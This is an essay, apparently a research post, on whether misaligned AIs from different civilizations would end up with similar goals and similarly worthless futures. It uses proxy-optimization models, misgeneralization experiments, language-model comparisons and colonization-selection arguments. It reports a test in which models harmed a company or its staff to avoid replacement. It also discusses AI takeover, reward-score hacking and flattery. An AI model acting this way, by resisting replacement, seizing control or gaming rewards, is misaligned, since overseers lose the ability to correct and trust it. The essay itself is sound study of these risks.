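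The agents also favored objects that shared features with those they had trained on, and features from the first stage of training kept some of their value after the second. In Brown and Young's model, training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to how similar the two are to the network. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. Brown and Young used one type of network and ran each training history only once, so the details may not carry over to other systems.

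These results suggest that a learned goal usually resembles the training target in some way, but which way depends on the network, how it receives its input, and chance. AIs from different planets would differ in all three, and in what their makers trained them to do. However, the agents in these experiments are tiny. A superintelligent AI could examine and revise its own goals, and nobody knows whether that would remove the accidental features of those goals or make them permanent.

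### When a proxy ruins what its makers wanted

Misaligned AIs with different goals could still lead to equally worthless futures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies when pursuing a proxy destroys most of what people value.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about. Utility *U* increases with each attribute, but a resource limit *C* keeps them from all growing without end, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The AI's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

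"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes cannot fall below zero. It ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. The designers lose two things they cared about but keep about 71% of the possible utility.

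Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its proxy objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to score higher on the proxy.

Whether this is a disaster depends on the shape of *U* and *C* and on how low the floors are. Suppose that for every utility level *u*, the set of states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least *u* is compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any proxy that omits something, and however low *u* is, a sufficiently low floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the AI eventually brings utility down to *u* or less. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is no such guarantee.

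They also give a simpler sufficient condition. *U* and *C* must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource must never rise and must eventually approach zero. The resources needed per unit of increase in any attribute must also stay above some fixed positive amount.

In this model, the makers can avoid ruin by replacing the proxy as conditions change. But this works only while they can still change the AI's goal, and they can't once a misaligned AI has taken control of their future.

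### Two civilizations that measure different things

The model can be extended to two civilizations. Suppose humans care about four attributes and aliens care about four others. Any AI has 100 units of resources to divide among the eight, and none of them can fall below 1. Each species values a future at the fourth root of the product of its own four attributes. This makes balance important, because a large amount of one attribute can't easily replace another. (The logarithm of this value satisfies the simpler condition above.)

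Human developers can measure only one of the four human attributes, and their misaligned AI maximizes that one. The aliens' misaligned AI likewise maximizes one of the aliens' attributes.

| Outcome | Use of the 100 units | Value to humans | Value to aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned human-made AI | 24 for each human attribute, 1 for each alien one | 24 | 1 |
| Aligned alien-made AI | 24 for each alien attribute, 1 for each human one | 1 | 24 |
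| Misaligned human-made AI | 93 for one human attribute, 1 for each of the other seven | 3.1 | 1 |
| Misaligned alien-made AI | 93 for one alien attribute, 1 for each of the other seven | 1 | 3.1 |

The two misaligned AIs want completely different things, and each leaves its makers with 87% less than they could have had. By human standards, the two aligned outcomes differ by 23 points and the two misaligned ones by only 2.1. Both statements of the claim therefore hold in this example, although the AIs' goals have not converged.

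The floor makes a large difference. The next table shows the value to humans for three floors, with each value as a percentage of the aligned human-made AI's result in brackets.

| Floor | Aligned human-made AI | Misaligned human-made AI | Misaligned alien-made AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 13.2 (88%) | 10 (67%) |
| 1 | 24 | 3.1 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| 0.1 | 24.9 | 0.56 (2.3%) | 0.1 (0.4%) |

With a floor of 10, a misaligned AI does fairly little harm. The way the attributes combine matters just as much. If humans valued the sum of their four attributes, the misaligned human-made AI would produce 93 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 96, the same as the aligned one. A proxy ruins the future only if the things it omits can fall very low and nothing else makes up for them. The theorem does not establish that human values are like this, though many people assume they are.

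Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without a list of attributes. They calculate how many bits of information about the makers' preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. Under their assumptions, it must contain at least *D*/*p* bits, where *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences.

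Suppose an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an unrelated goal gives about 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Developers already train AI on far more data. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they suppose that describing one acceptable outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though they prove a version with a weaker assumption. The result is stronger evidence that a poorly informed proxy is dangerous than that a well-informed one is impossible.

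An AI made by aliens who never encountered humans is an extreme case of a poorly informed proxy for human wants, because it has information about them only where the two species happen to want the same things. Marklund and colleagues expect unrelated goals to produce almost nothing of value, so humans should expect roughly the same from an alien-made AI. A misaligned human-made AI has more information about human wants, but its results could be just as bad, or they could fall just short of acceptable.

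### Soares's contrast between evolution and training

Soares has a different reason to expect misaligned AIs to be alike. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he argues that the ways in which a misaligned AI would probably differ from an evolved species point to "a much more homogeneous and simple future". He compares evolution with gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in many small steps, and lists four differences:

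- Evolved aliens are more likely to have a genome that is separate from the wiring of their brains, and everything they inherit has to pass through it.
- They are more likely to have gone through social bottlenecks.
- Evolution selects directly for leaving descendants over many generations, while developers in a hurry select for whatever makes an AI smart soonest.
- Evolution tends to build things that last and multiply. Developers train an AI to be good at tasks that they hope require intelligence.

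Soares thinks a training target breaks up into many separate drives, which he calls its "shatterings". Humans, for example, want food, love and much else, not only descendants. He expects the shatterings of evolution's target to overlap more with human values than the shatterings of a target like "be smart".

The list gives better support for the claim that an AI's goals would overlap less with human values than for the claim that they would be simpler. Less overlap supports convergence of worth, but Soares does not explain why any of the four differences would make an AI's goals simpler. A genome that limits what a species can inherit might even favor simple drives in evolved creatures. Soares acknowledges that some aliens may also have simple goals, and that humans are only one example to generalize from.

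"Homogeneous" can also mean either that a single future is uniform throughout or that several futures resemble each other. If the total value of a future to an AI is the sum of the values of its parts, the AI's best plan is to find the arrangement of matter with the most value per kilogram and repeat it everywhere. Soares's usual picture is a universe full of copies of one tiny molecular shape. That future is uniform, but another AI might fill its region with a different shape. Even an AI whose goal took a million pages to describe would make endless copies of a single arrangement if value added up this way, so a uniform future doesn't require a simple goal.

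One of the four differences could support a stronger conclusion. Soares argues that developers who train for intelligence as fast as possible are likely to win a race to build superintelligent AI. If developers on other planets also race, the AIs that take over might all come from that kind of training, whatever their makers valued. But the training tasks would still differ, and in small agents much smaller differences are enough to change the goal.

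### Simple in which language?

A common way to define simplicity is by description length. A goal's complexity is then the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, so it depends on the programming language. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a measure of this kind in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and suggest that readers think of a simplified version of Python.

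A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ in length by at most *c* bits. This holds because a program in one language can run in the other when preceded by a translator of fixed length. For an object as complex as an encyclopedia, *c* is negligible. But a translator can take thousands of bits, while a simple goal might need only a few dozen, so the theorem guarantees very little about which of two simple goals is simpler.

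Suppose the shortest description of the paperclip goal is 20 bits long in the "language" of a human-made AI and 30 bits long in that of an alien-made AI, while the goal of computing pi takes 30 bits in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose also that training favors simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The human-made AI is then 1,024 times as likely to end up with the paperclip goal as the pi goal, and the alien-made AI is 1,024 times as likely to end up with the pi goal. The same bias toward simplicity therefore leads the two AIs to different goals, which is consistent with the theorem whenever *c* is at least 10.

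A neural network's goals aren't written as programs, but its design and inputs similarly affect which goals are simple for it. Yellow is simple for a person, but the agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes received it as a combination of two separate signals. The senses and internal concepts of an alien-made AI could differ from those of a human-made AI much more than these agents' differ from a person's.

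Any AI that can settle space has to predict the same physical universe, so energy, atoms and numbers are probably easy for any capable mind to represent. But even if AIs agree about which concepts are simple, there are still many simple goals. There are about a million strings of 20 bits. If each one described a different goal, two AIs that used the same language to describe goals and each picked a string at random would pick the same goal about once in a million times.

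Simplicity is more useful as an argument about how much an outcome is worth. As a reference point for how bad a catastrophe is, Marklund and colleagues use the value to humans of a world whose history is very simple and unrelated to human preferences. They give two examples of worlds that count as simple when described in Python. One is random, with every possible state equally likely at each moment, and the other stays in a single state that is easy to describe. These worlds look nothing alike, but a person would probably consider both about equally worthless.

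### Three pictures of failure

Misaligned AIs from independent civilizations might all share one goal, have widely varying, unrelated goals, or each have a goal close to what its own makers wanted. The table shows what each possibility implies.

| Picture | Conduct | Goals | Worth by human standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common goal | Converges | Converge | Converges if the AIs have similar resources |
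| Wide scatter | Converges among AIs with open-ended goals | Do not converge | Converges if few goals lead to anything people value or dread |
| Near misses | Mostly converges, but the AIs may keep different scruples | Cluster around each species' values | May not converge |

AIs might come to share a goal if they adopted their makers' means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a prize only through a stepping stone. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends on the stepping stone. After each prize, it returns to the start and usually has to wait a long time for its next chance. If the prize gives a reward of 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that keeps pursuing the prize receives about 1 per step.

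People value the stepping stone because it leads to the prize, but developers who learn from people's choices may wrongly conclude that people value it for its own sake. Suppose the developers assign the stepping stone a reward of 5. The agent can now earn 5 per step by staying there forever, but only about 1 per step by pursuing the prize. So it stays, and by the developers' real standard it loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

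Energy, matter and survival are useful means for almost any civilization. If AIs came to pursue them for their own sake, AIs from different planets could end up with the same goal. This is speculative, and the experiments offer little support for it. The agent that hoarded keys did pursue a means as an end, but keys were useful only in that game. Developers seem more likely to mistakenly reward means specific to a task, such as keys, than energy in general.

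The differences between agents with identical training better fit the view that failed alignment produces widely scattered goals. So does a passage Soares quotes, in which a long series of accidents during development leaves an AI with a goal nobody could have predicted. Aldred also expects scatter, but because failed alignment removes some of the effects of natural selection. Widely scattered goals would make misaligned AIs interchangeable to humans but not to each other, like the paperclip and pi AIs.

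**Near misses.** Failed alignment might produce goals close to the intended ones. Brown and Young's agents give this some support, since they valued objects that resembled the ones they had trained on. This possibility also most weakens the claim that misaligned outcomes converge. In the example with two civilizations, suppose the human developers can measure three of their four attributes, and their AI maximizes the product of those three. With a floor of 1 unit for every attribute, the AI gives each of the three about 31.7 units. The result is worth 13.3 to humans, or 56% of what an aligned AI would achieve. The aliens' equivalent failure is worth 1 to humans, so the gap between the two misaligned outcomes grows from 2.1 points to 12.3.

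Pursuing a nearly correct goal can still lose most of the possible value. With a floor of 0.1, the same AI preserves only 31% of that value, because the one attribute it ignores falls so low. But the aliens' AI preserves just 0.4% for humans at that floor, so the two AIs are still far from interchangeable.

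## What a misaligned AI inherits from its makers

Near misses are one case of a broader objection to convergence. An AI learns its concepts from its makers' records and gets its rewards from their judgments, and their institutions decide what work it does and whom it competes against. An AI that escapes their control has still gone through all of this, so its goals may reflect its makers even if they would hate what it does. A misaligned AI from Earth would then differ from an alien-made one because humans differ from aliens.

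### Records, judgments and institutions

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. People wrote most of this text, and much of the rest comes from models that learned from people. The model therefore picks up concepts such as debt, insult and friendship before anyone trains it to do a job, and a model made by aliens would pick up the aliens' concepts. A network probably learns a goal more readily if it already has the concepts to represent it, so training on its makers' records makes some goals more likely than others.

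Developers then train the model on people's judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If the raters enjoy flattery, the model learns to flatter. A species that distrusted praise would produce AIs with some other fault.

Institutions matter because they choose what AIs are trained to do, such as making money for a company or winning battles for an army. Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), considers it plausible that AIs trained only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, would be more likely to become spiteful. A spiteful AI wants other agents to fail, even when it gains nothing else from their failure. A species with a long history of war might train more of its AIs only on zero-sum games.

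A misaligned AI can inherit something from its makers without sharing their values. Suppose developers train an AI to write stories, and a computer stores the scores human raters give each story. Good stories, pleased raters and high stored scores nearly always occur together in training, so the AI could end up wanting any of the three.

| Terminal goal | What the AI makes from a star | Trace of its makers |
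|---|---|---|
| Stories of the kind the raters liked | Endless stories suited to one species' tastes | Strong |
| Pleased raters | Beings or machines that react as a pleased rater would | Strong |
| High stored scores | Computer memory holding the largest possible numbers | Almost none |

An AI made by aliens could fail in the same ways, with alien stories and raters in place of human ones. Only the goal of high stored scores would lead to nearly the same future in both cases, because memory full of large numbers looks much the same whoever the raters were. A more capable AI is better able to learn how its training works, and so to discover that a stored score exists, but it wouldn't necessarily want a high one.

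### Minds modeled on brains

The philosopher Susan Schneider expects a more direct kind of inheritance. According to UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, her premise is that the most advanced alien civilizations would be AI. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) asks how such aliens would think and singles out biologically inspired superintelligences, whose design derives from the brains of the original species. Engineers might copy the workings of a brain, or a species might gradually replace its own brains with artificial parts. Either way, the resulting mind could keep features of the original, such as how it organizes memory or combines simple concepts into complex ones. Someone who studied the original species could then predict something about how its artificial descendants think.

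This argument is mainly about how a mind works, and two minds with the same kind of memory can want different things. But a close copy of a brain would probably include its drives as well, because evolution did not store hunger, fear and the desire for status in a separate part that engineers could easily leave out. If engineers copied a brain and then lost control of the copy, its goals might resemble those of an unusually ambitious member of their species.

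In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, however, Schneider warns that a superintelligence could rewrite the moral principles its designers programmed into it. Omohundro and Bostrom, by contrast, expect an AI to protect its terminal goals. Both views could be right if the programmed principles were never among those goals. The AI would then discard the principles and keep its terminal goals, including any drives that came with the brain.

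Schneider's argument applies less directly to language models. Their developers train them on what people have written, and writing captures only part of a mind. Other civilizations might copy brains, or train AIs in simulated worlds without any records of their makers. How much a misaligned AI inherits could therefore vary between civilizations.

### Whether inheritance survives a takeover

A misaligned AI's makers presumably trained it not to take control. Their failure is a reason to doubt that the rest of their training worked.

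Finnveden doubts that people could give an AI a significant fraction of human values without also being able to make it safe. Human values seem complex, so instilling them would require precise control over what the AI learns. Developers with that much control could presumably also teach it to accept correction. On this reasoning, the makers of an AI that took over lacked the control they needed to pass on their values.

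Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* allows that a misaligned AI might inherit more from its makers. Although it grants that a takeover suggests alignment techniques failed completely, it notes that developers might have partly succeeded in giving the AI the values they wanted and failed only to make it averse to seizing power to pursue them.

The disagreement depends on whether failures to teach an AI values and failures to teach it norms have a common cause. Suppose developers try to teach an AI most of their values, along with norms such as honesty and obedience that would keep it from seizing power, and the AI takes over if it doesn't learn the norms. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. The AI learns the values with probability *p* if alignment is easy and 1 − *p* if it is hard, and the same probabilities apply to the norms. Given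 either difficulty, whether it learns the values is independent of whether it learns the norms.

Before anyone knows how the training went, the AI has a 50% chance of sharing most of its makers' values. After a takeover, the probability that alignment was hard is *p*, so the chance that the AI shares those values is (1 − *p*) × *p* + *p* × (1 − *p*), or 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 48% if *p* is 0.6, and 18% if *p* is 0.9. An AI that shares its makers' values may be less inclined to take over. If it takes over only half the time when the norms fail, the 18% becomes about 10%.

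One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that the difficulty of alignment strongly affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. The commenter thinks alignment may be fairly easy if developers rely mostly on text prediction and a little feedback, but is likely to be much harder if they use a lot of outcome-based training, as OpenAI did for o1. Such training rewards a correct solution however the AI reached it, so the resulting AI is shaped less by how people think.

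Uncertainty about AIs' values makes the inference stronger. As the discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out, people know much less about future AIs' values than about other people's. Suppose the quality of AIs' values is normally distributed, and only AIs that score more than 1 point below the mean take over. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the AIs that take over average 1.5 points below the mean. If it is 3 points, they average 3.1 points below.

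An AI could score low by human standards and still carry traces of its makers. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the worry that current methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. Human tasks and human raters would still have determined which drives earned rewards, so an AI made by aliens would have different ones. This supports the view that misaligned AI outcomes scatter across civilizations rather than converge.

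Finnveden thinks that some simpler traits might survive a failure of alignment. Developers would never get something as complex as human values without a highly targeted search, but a lack of spite, or some desire for humans to get what they want, could be common under some training methods. If so, the traits that survive a takeover would mostly be easy to produce, and other civilizations could easily produce many of the same ones, perhaps by accident. Misaligned AIs from two civilizations might then both lack spite, or both have it, while building completely different things.

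Finnveden also gives a reason to think that an AI inherits less than its training data suggests. In *Implications of ECL*, he treats evolved aliens and misaligned AIs separately, partly because evolved aliens probably have more human-like minds and face more human-like decisions. Unlike aliens, a misaligned AI made by humans has read a great deal of human writing, but reading about a way of life may affect an agent's goals less than living it. The AI has never had a body or raised children, and it can copy itself.

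### How alike existing models are

Several developers have built large language models separately, so researchers can compare them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and used these choices to estimate how much utility each model assigned to each outcome. More capable models had more similar utilities. The differences among models of similar ability also shrank as ability rose. The paper calls this *utility convergence*.

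Larger models' choices were also more consistent, and came closer to maximizing expected utility even in uncertain situations where the researchers didn't state the probabilities. This consistency makes the comparison more meaningful, because a list of utilities reveals little about a model whose choices contradict each other. But the models were only answering questions, and a model might act differently if it had real power.

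Models from different developers also give similar answers to open-ended questions. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver, and human writers have long used both images.

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where a model sometimes faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer sometimes harmed the company or its staff when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. This convergence in conduct is consistent with the argument that survival helps with most goals, but it may also reflect the models' training data, which included many stories in which a threatened AI turns on its makers.

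Other tests found differences between developers' models. In early 2026, a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research center, gave models 30 moral dilemmas set in imagined worlds. Each model had to favor human welfare, reducing suffering, or the norms of the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term in *AI creation and the cosmic host* for the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale.

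Anthropic's Claude models leaned toward human welfare. Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and cosmic norms 7%. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare about 20 percentage points more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 strongly favored reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms the most, but only 18% of the time, and ranked them last in 66% of cases. Nearly all the other models almost always ranked them last.

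The researcher then gave the models a long written statement of principles based on 90% confidence that a cosmic host exists. The share of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that favored cosmic norms rose by 17 points. The statement affected three Claude models differently, although the same company made all three.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
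| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | 0 | +3 points |

Each of the 30 dilemmas accounts for 3.3 points, so the changes in Opus 4.6 amount to about one dilemma. The researcher ran most tests three times and some only once, and warns that the models may have matched familiar patterns without reasoning about the cases. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to fiction. A statement in a prompt may also be too weak to override what a model learned in training.

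Longer conversations showed a persistent focus on humans. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the subject, the copy instructed to be more sympathetic to cosmic norms had largely given up by about the 23rd turn. Even Gemini justified its boldest proposals by their benefits for human civilization. Both models argued against aggressive expansion into space, although the argument from instrumental convergence implies that AIs with open-ended goals would pursue it. But advice to humans is weak evidence of what an AI would do with its own resources.

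The differences between developers may not last. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to humans and to suffering than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and its answers were closer to those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models. This is only one model, but the change fits the trend in *Utility Engineering*.

### Why similar models are weak evidence about aliens

AI models from different companies do not have independent origins. They learned from much of the same human text, they have similar architectures, and their developers read each other's research and want similar products. Their shared habit of comparing time to a river could come from human writers, who would have no influence on an alien-made AI.

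A simple model shows why similarity between AIs with the same makers reveals little about how similar AIs from independent civilizations would be. Suppose an AI scores many possible outcomes, and each score is the sum of three independent parts: one common to AIs of every origin, one common to AIs with the same makers, and one specific to a single training run. Let *s*, *m* and *r* be their shares of the variance in scores, so that *s* + *m* + *r* = 1. The scores of two AIs with the same makers then have a correlation of *s* + *m*, while those of two AIs from independent civilizations have a correlation of only *s*.

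We treat all humans as one set of makers and assume that two models from Earth have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows three ways this correlation could arise.

| Explanation | *s* | *m* | *r* | Two AIs from Earth | One from Earth, one alien-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capable AIs come to want similar things | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AIs inherit their preferences from their makers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
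| Both, equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Comparisons between models from Earth can't separate *s* from *m*. If similarity increases with scale, *r* is shrinking, but either *s* or *m* could be growing. Larger models might be approaching preferences that any capable mind would have, or they might be absorbing human preferences more accurately.

The three shares also correspond roughly to the pictures of one common goal, near misses and wide scatter. A large *m* fits near misses, but it would also fit AIs that kept their makers' quirks and lost their makers' values, such as the AI that wants its raters to be pleased.

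Another problem is that most of these comparisons involve models that developers trained to be helpful and considered good enough to release. A misaligned AI results from a serious failure, which could change all three shares. If Finnveden is right about what a takeover implies, *m* should be much smaller among AIs that take over than among the models people use now.

### AlphaZero and human chess

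AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It soon played far better than any person. If its play resembled human play, imitation could not be the reason, because it had seen no human games.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether they could predict concepts that human chess players use, such as king safety and material balance, from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. Many became predictable as training went on. They also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's assessment of a position. These values came to resemble the ones that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

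AlphaZero's openings matched human ones less well. Early human players nearly always moved the king's pawn first, and later generations tried a wider range of moves. AlphaZero started with all the legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them to a few. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, it soon favored the Berlin Defense, while human players have more often answered with a pawn move on the far side of the board. The method also can't detect concepts that humans lack, because it searches only for human ones.

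AlphaZero developed more independently of humans than any language model, though humans designed its network and search method. It is evidence about convergence in skills rather than goals, because the rules of chess gave it and human players the same goal. They discovered many of the same facts about how to win, and differed most where several moves were about equally good. The laws of physics are likewise the same for independent civilizations, so their AIs would probably make many of the same engineering discoveries, but those laws don't determine what an AI should want to build.

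### An experiment with separate cultures

A better test would need AIs with separate origins, failed training and no fixed goal in common. Researchers could approximate this with small AIs in simulated worlds:

1. Create ten worlds with different resources, dangers and senses. Fill each with simple learning agents that have their own set of needs and develop their own way of communicating, without any human text.
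2. Record what each population does and communicates. Train larger AIs on each record, with ten runs per world that differ only in their random seed.
3. Make two versions of each AI. Reward one for everything its population needs, and the other through a faulty score that leaves out part of those needs. Use the same kind of fault in every world.
4. Put all 200 AIs in a new environment where they have much more power and receive no further rewards. Offer them choices among the same outcomes and estimate their utilities, as Mazeika and colleagues did for language models.

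Researchers could use the successful AIs to test the claim that aligned outcomes lie far apart. If it is right, successful AIs from different worlds should have very different utilities. For the failed AIs, researchers could estimate *s* from the correlation between AIs from different worlds, and *s* + *m* from the correlation between AIs from the same world. A high *s* would support the idea that failed AIs share a common goal. If *s* were low and *m* high, their goals would still reflect their makers. If both were low, their goals would depend mostly on accidents of training.

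Because the researchers chose each population's needs, they could also calculate how well every outcome met those needs. They could then see whether failed AIs with unrelated goals produce outcomes of similar worth, which comparing utilities alone would not show.

Researchers could address the disagreement about takeovers by varying the size of the fault. The faulty score could leave out a tenth of a population's needs in some runs and nine tenths in others. If *m* fell quickly as the fault grew, serious failures would erase most of what an AI inherits. If it fell slowly, even an AI that had escaped its makers' control would probably resemble them in some way. Researchers should look separately at the AIs that seized control from their population when they had the chance, since the claim is about these AIs.

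Ten worlds are a small sample, however many AIs each one produces, because AIs from one world share its history. The network design should also vary between worlds. Otherwise, an effect of the shared design would count toward *s* and look like convergence. Finnveden suggests studying how an AI's "personality" depends on its training, and expects large changes in design or early training data to reveal deeper differences than small adjustments at the end. That is a reason to build each culture from the start rather than give one existing model ten different sets of instructions.

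A cheaper version would use human text from different languages or periods. It could show whether fairly small cultural differences survive failed training, but it could not measure *s*, because humans wrote all the text. The simulated worlds have a milder form of the same weakness, because human researchers would choose the needs and dangers in each one. The AIs in these worlds, like the small game-playing agents, would be too simple to revise their own goals, so the results would apply only to the goals AIs have when training ends.

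## How competition for space could make values more alike

Training and inheritance shape the goals an AI starts with, but competition could change which goals are common among the agents that control most of the universe. If the agents that care most about expanding end up with most of the territory, AIs of different origin might come to resemble each other even if their original goals were unrelated. Competition could therefore make terminal goals more alike, whereas the usefulness of resources for almost any goal is a reason to expect only similar conduct.

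### Hanson's colonization wave

The economist Robin Hanson made the argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Many seeds die on the way. The first to arrive keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from light-years away. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or change, that colonies act independently, and that the wave of colonization travels a long way before it meets another.

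A colony that stays longer at an oasis can launch more seeds, but its descendants spread more slowly. Suppose each seed flies 10 light-years at half the speed of light, and seven in eight die. A new colony can build one seed, and this number doubles every ten years. After 30 years it launches eight seeds, and on average one survives. The flight takes another 20 years, so this line of colonies advances 10 light-years every 50 years. A colony that waits 40 years launches 16 seeds and gets two survivors on average, but its line needs 60 years for each step. After 3,000 years the faster line is 600 light-years out and the slower one only 500, so the best stars are already taken when the slower line reaches them.

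Hanson shows that each colony at the front of a colonization wave leaves just one surviving successor on average. If it left more, its descendants could trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. Far from the origin, the colonists in front would therefore mainly value whatever keeps them there, regardless of what the founders wanted. Those who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

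However, most of the settled volume lies far behind the front, and values there may change again. In a March 1998 email, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last, but conceded that someone would have to work out a model (*Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, 1998). The finished paper leaves open how preferences drift behind the front and what happens if slower colonists with different preferences follow the first wave. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first one's speed, would cover about half as much volume as the first.

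### Selection within and between civilizations

Jim Buhler generalized the idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, part of the series *What values will control the Future?* (2023). Other things being equal, we should expect values that lead to more expansion to be more common among the civilizations and AIs that hold the most resources. Buhler considers this trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is. He separates selection among the members of one civilization from selection among civilizations, and the two have different requirements.

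| Requirement | Within a civilization | Between civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Groups or colonies with different values, and new differences as they copy or revise themselves | Civilizations that differ in how much or how fast they want to expand |
| Competition | Freedom to act on those values, and open territory for whoever arrives first | The same open territory, or enough of it for the faster one to settle more |
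| Time | Many generations of colonies | One long period of expansion |

The number of generations matters because advantages within a civilization compound. Suppose one colony in 10,000 has a variant of its civilization's values that gives it 1% more surviving daughter colonies per generation. After ten generations the variant is still very rare. After 1,000 generations it has grown about 21,000-fold relative to the others and makes up 68% of all colonies. A civilization that expands 1% faster than another gets about 3% more volume, but only once, because civilizations don't have daughter civilizations that repeat the contest. Buhler, crediting Hanson, likewise sees much more room for selection within a civilization than between civilizations.

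But a civilization may not need many generations to settle space. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan in which probes fly directly to distant galaxies and their descendants spread to the stars there. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only ten in hops of a billion light-years. Over ten generations, selection would have to be extremely harsh to change values much.

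Buhler gives two reasons why selection within a civilization could still be stronger than it seems. First, advanced AI might speed up selection. Second, people today can survive with almost any values, which Hanson has called an unusual luxury, but agents in a civilization devoted to expansion might not have that freedom.

### Two civilizations at slightly different speeds

Suppose two civilizations start expanding at the same time, so far apart that they never meet. One expands at 50% of the speed of light and the other at 51%. After a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, they hold spheres with radii of 500 and 510 million light-years. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the faster civilization holds 6.1% more space, since (510/500)³ = 1.061. If the speeds are 98% and 99%, the lead is 3.1%. Since nothing travels faster than light, no rival can lead a civilization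 expanding at 99% by more than 3.1%.

Extra energy also adds less and less speed as a probe gets faster. Accelerating a probe of mass *m* to speed *v* takes energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The next table shows what the faster civilization gains if it uses twice as much energy per kilogram of probe as the slower one.

| Slower civilization's speed | Faster civilization's speed | Volume held by the faster, relative to the slower |
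|---|---|---|
| 14.0% of light speed | 19.7% | 2.8 times |
| 41.7% | 55.3% | 2.3 times |
| 86.6% | 94.3% | 1.29 times |
| 99.6% | 99.9% | 1.009 times |

Speed is still an advantage in an expanding universe, because the expansion carries distant galaxies out of a slow probe's reach. By Sandberg's figures, a probe traveling at half the speed of light can get about 7.7 billion light-years if it repeatedly stops and accelerates again, while the limit at light speed is about 15.4 billion. The slower probe can therefore reach only an eighth of the volume.

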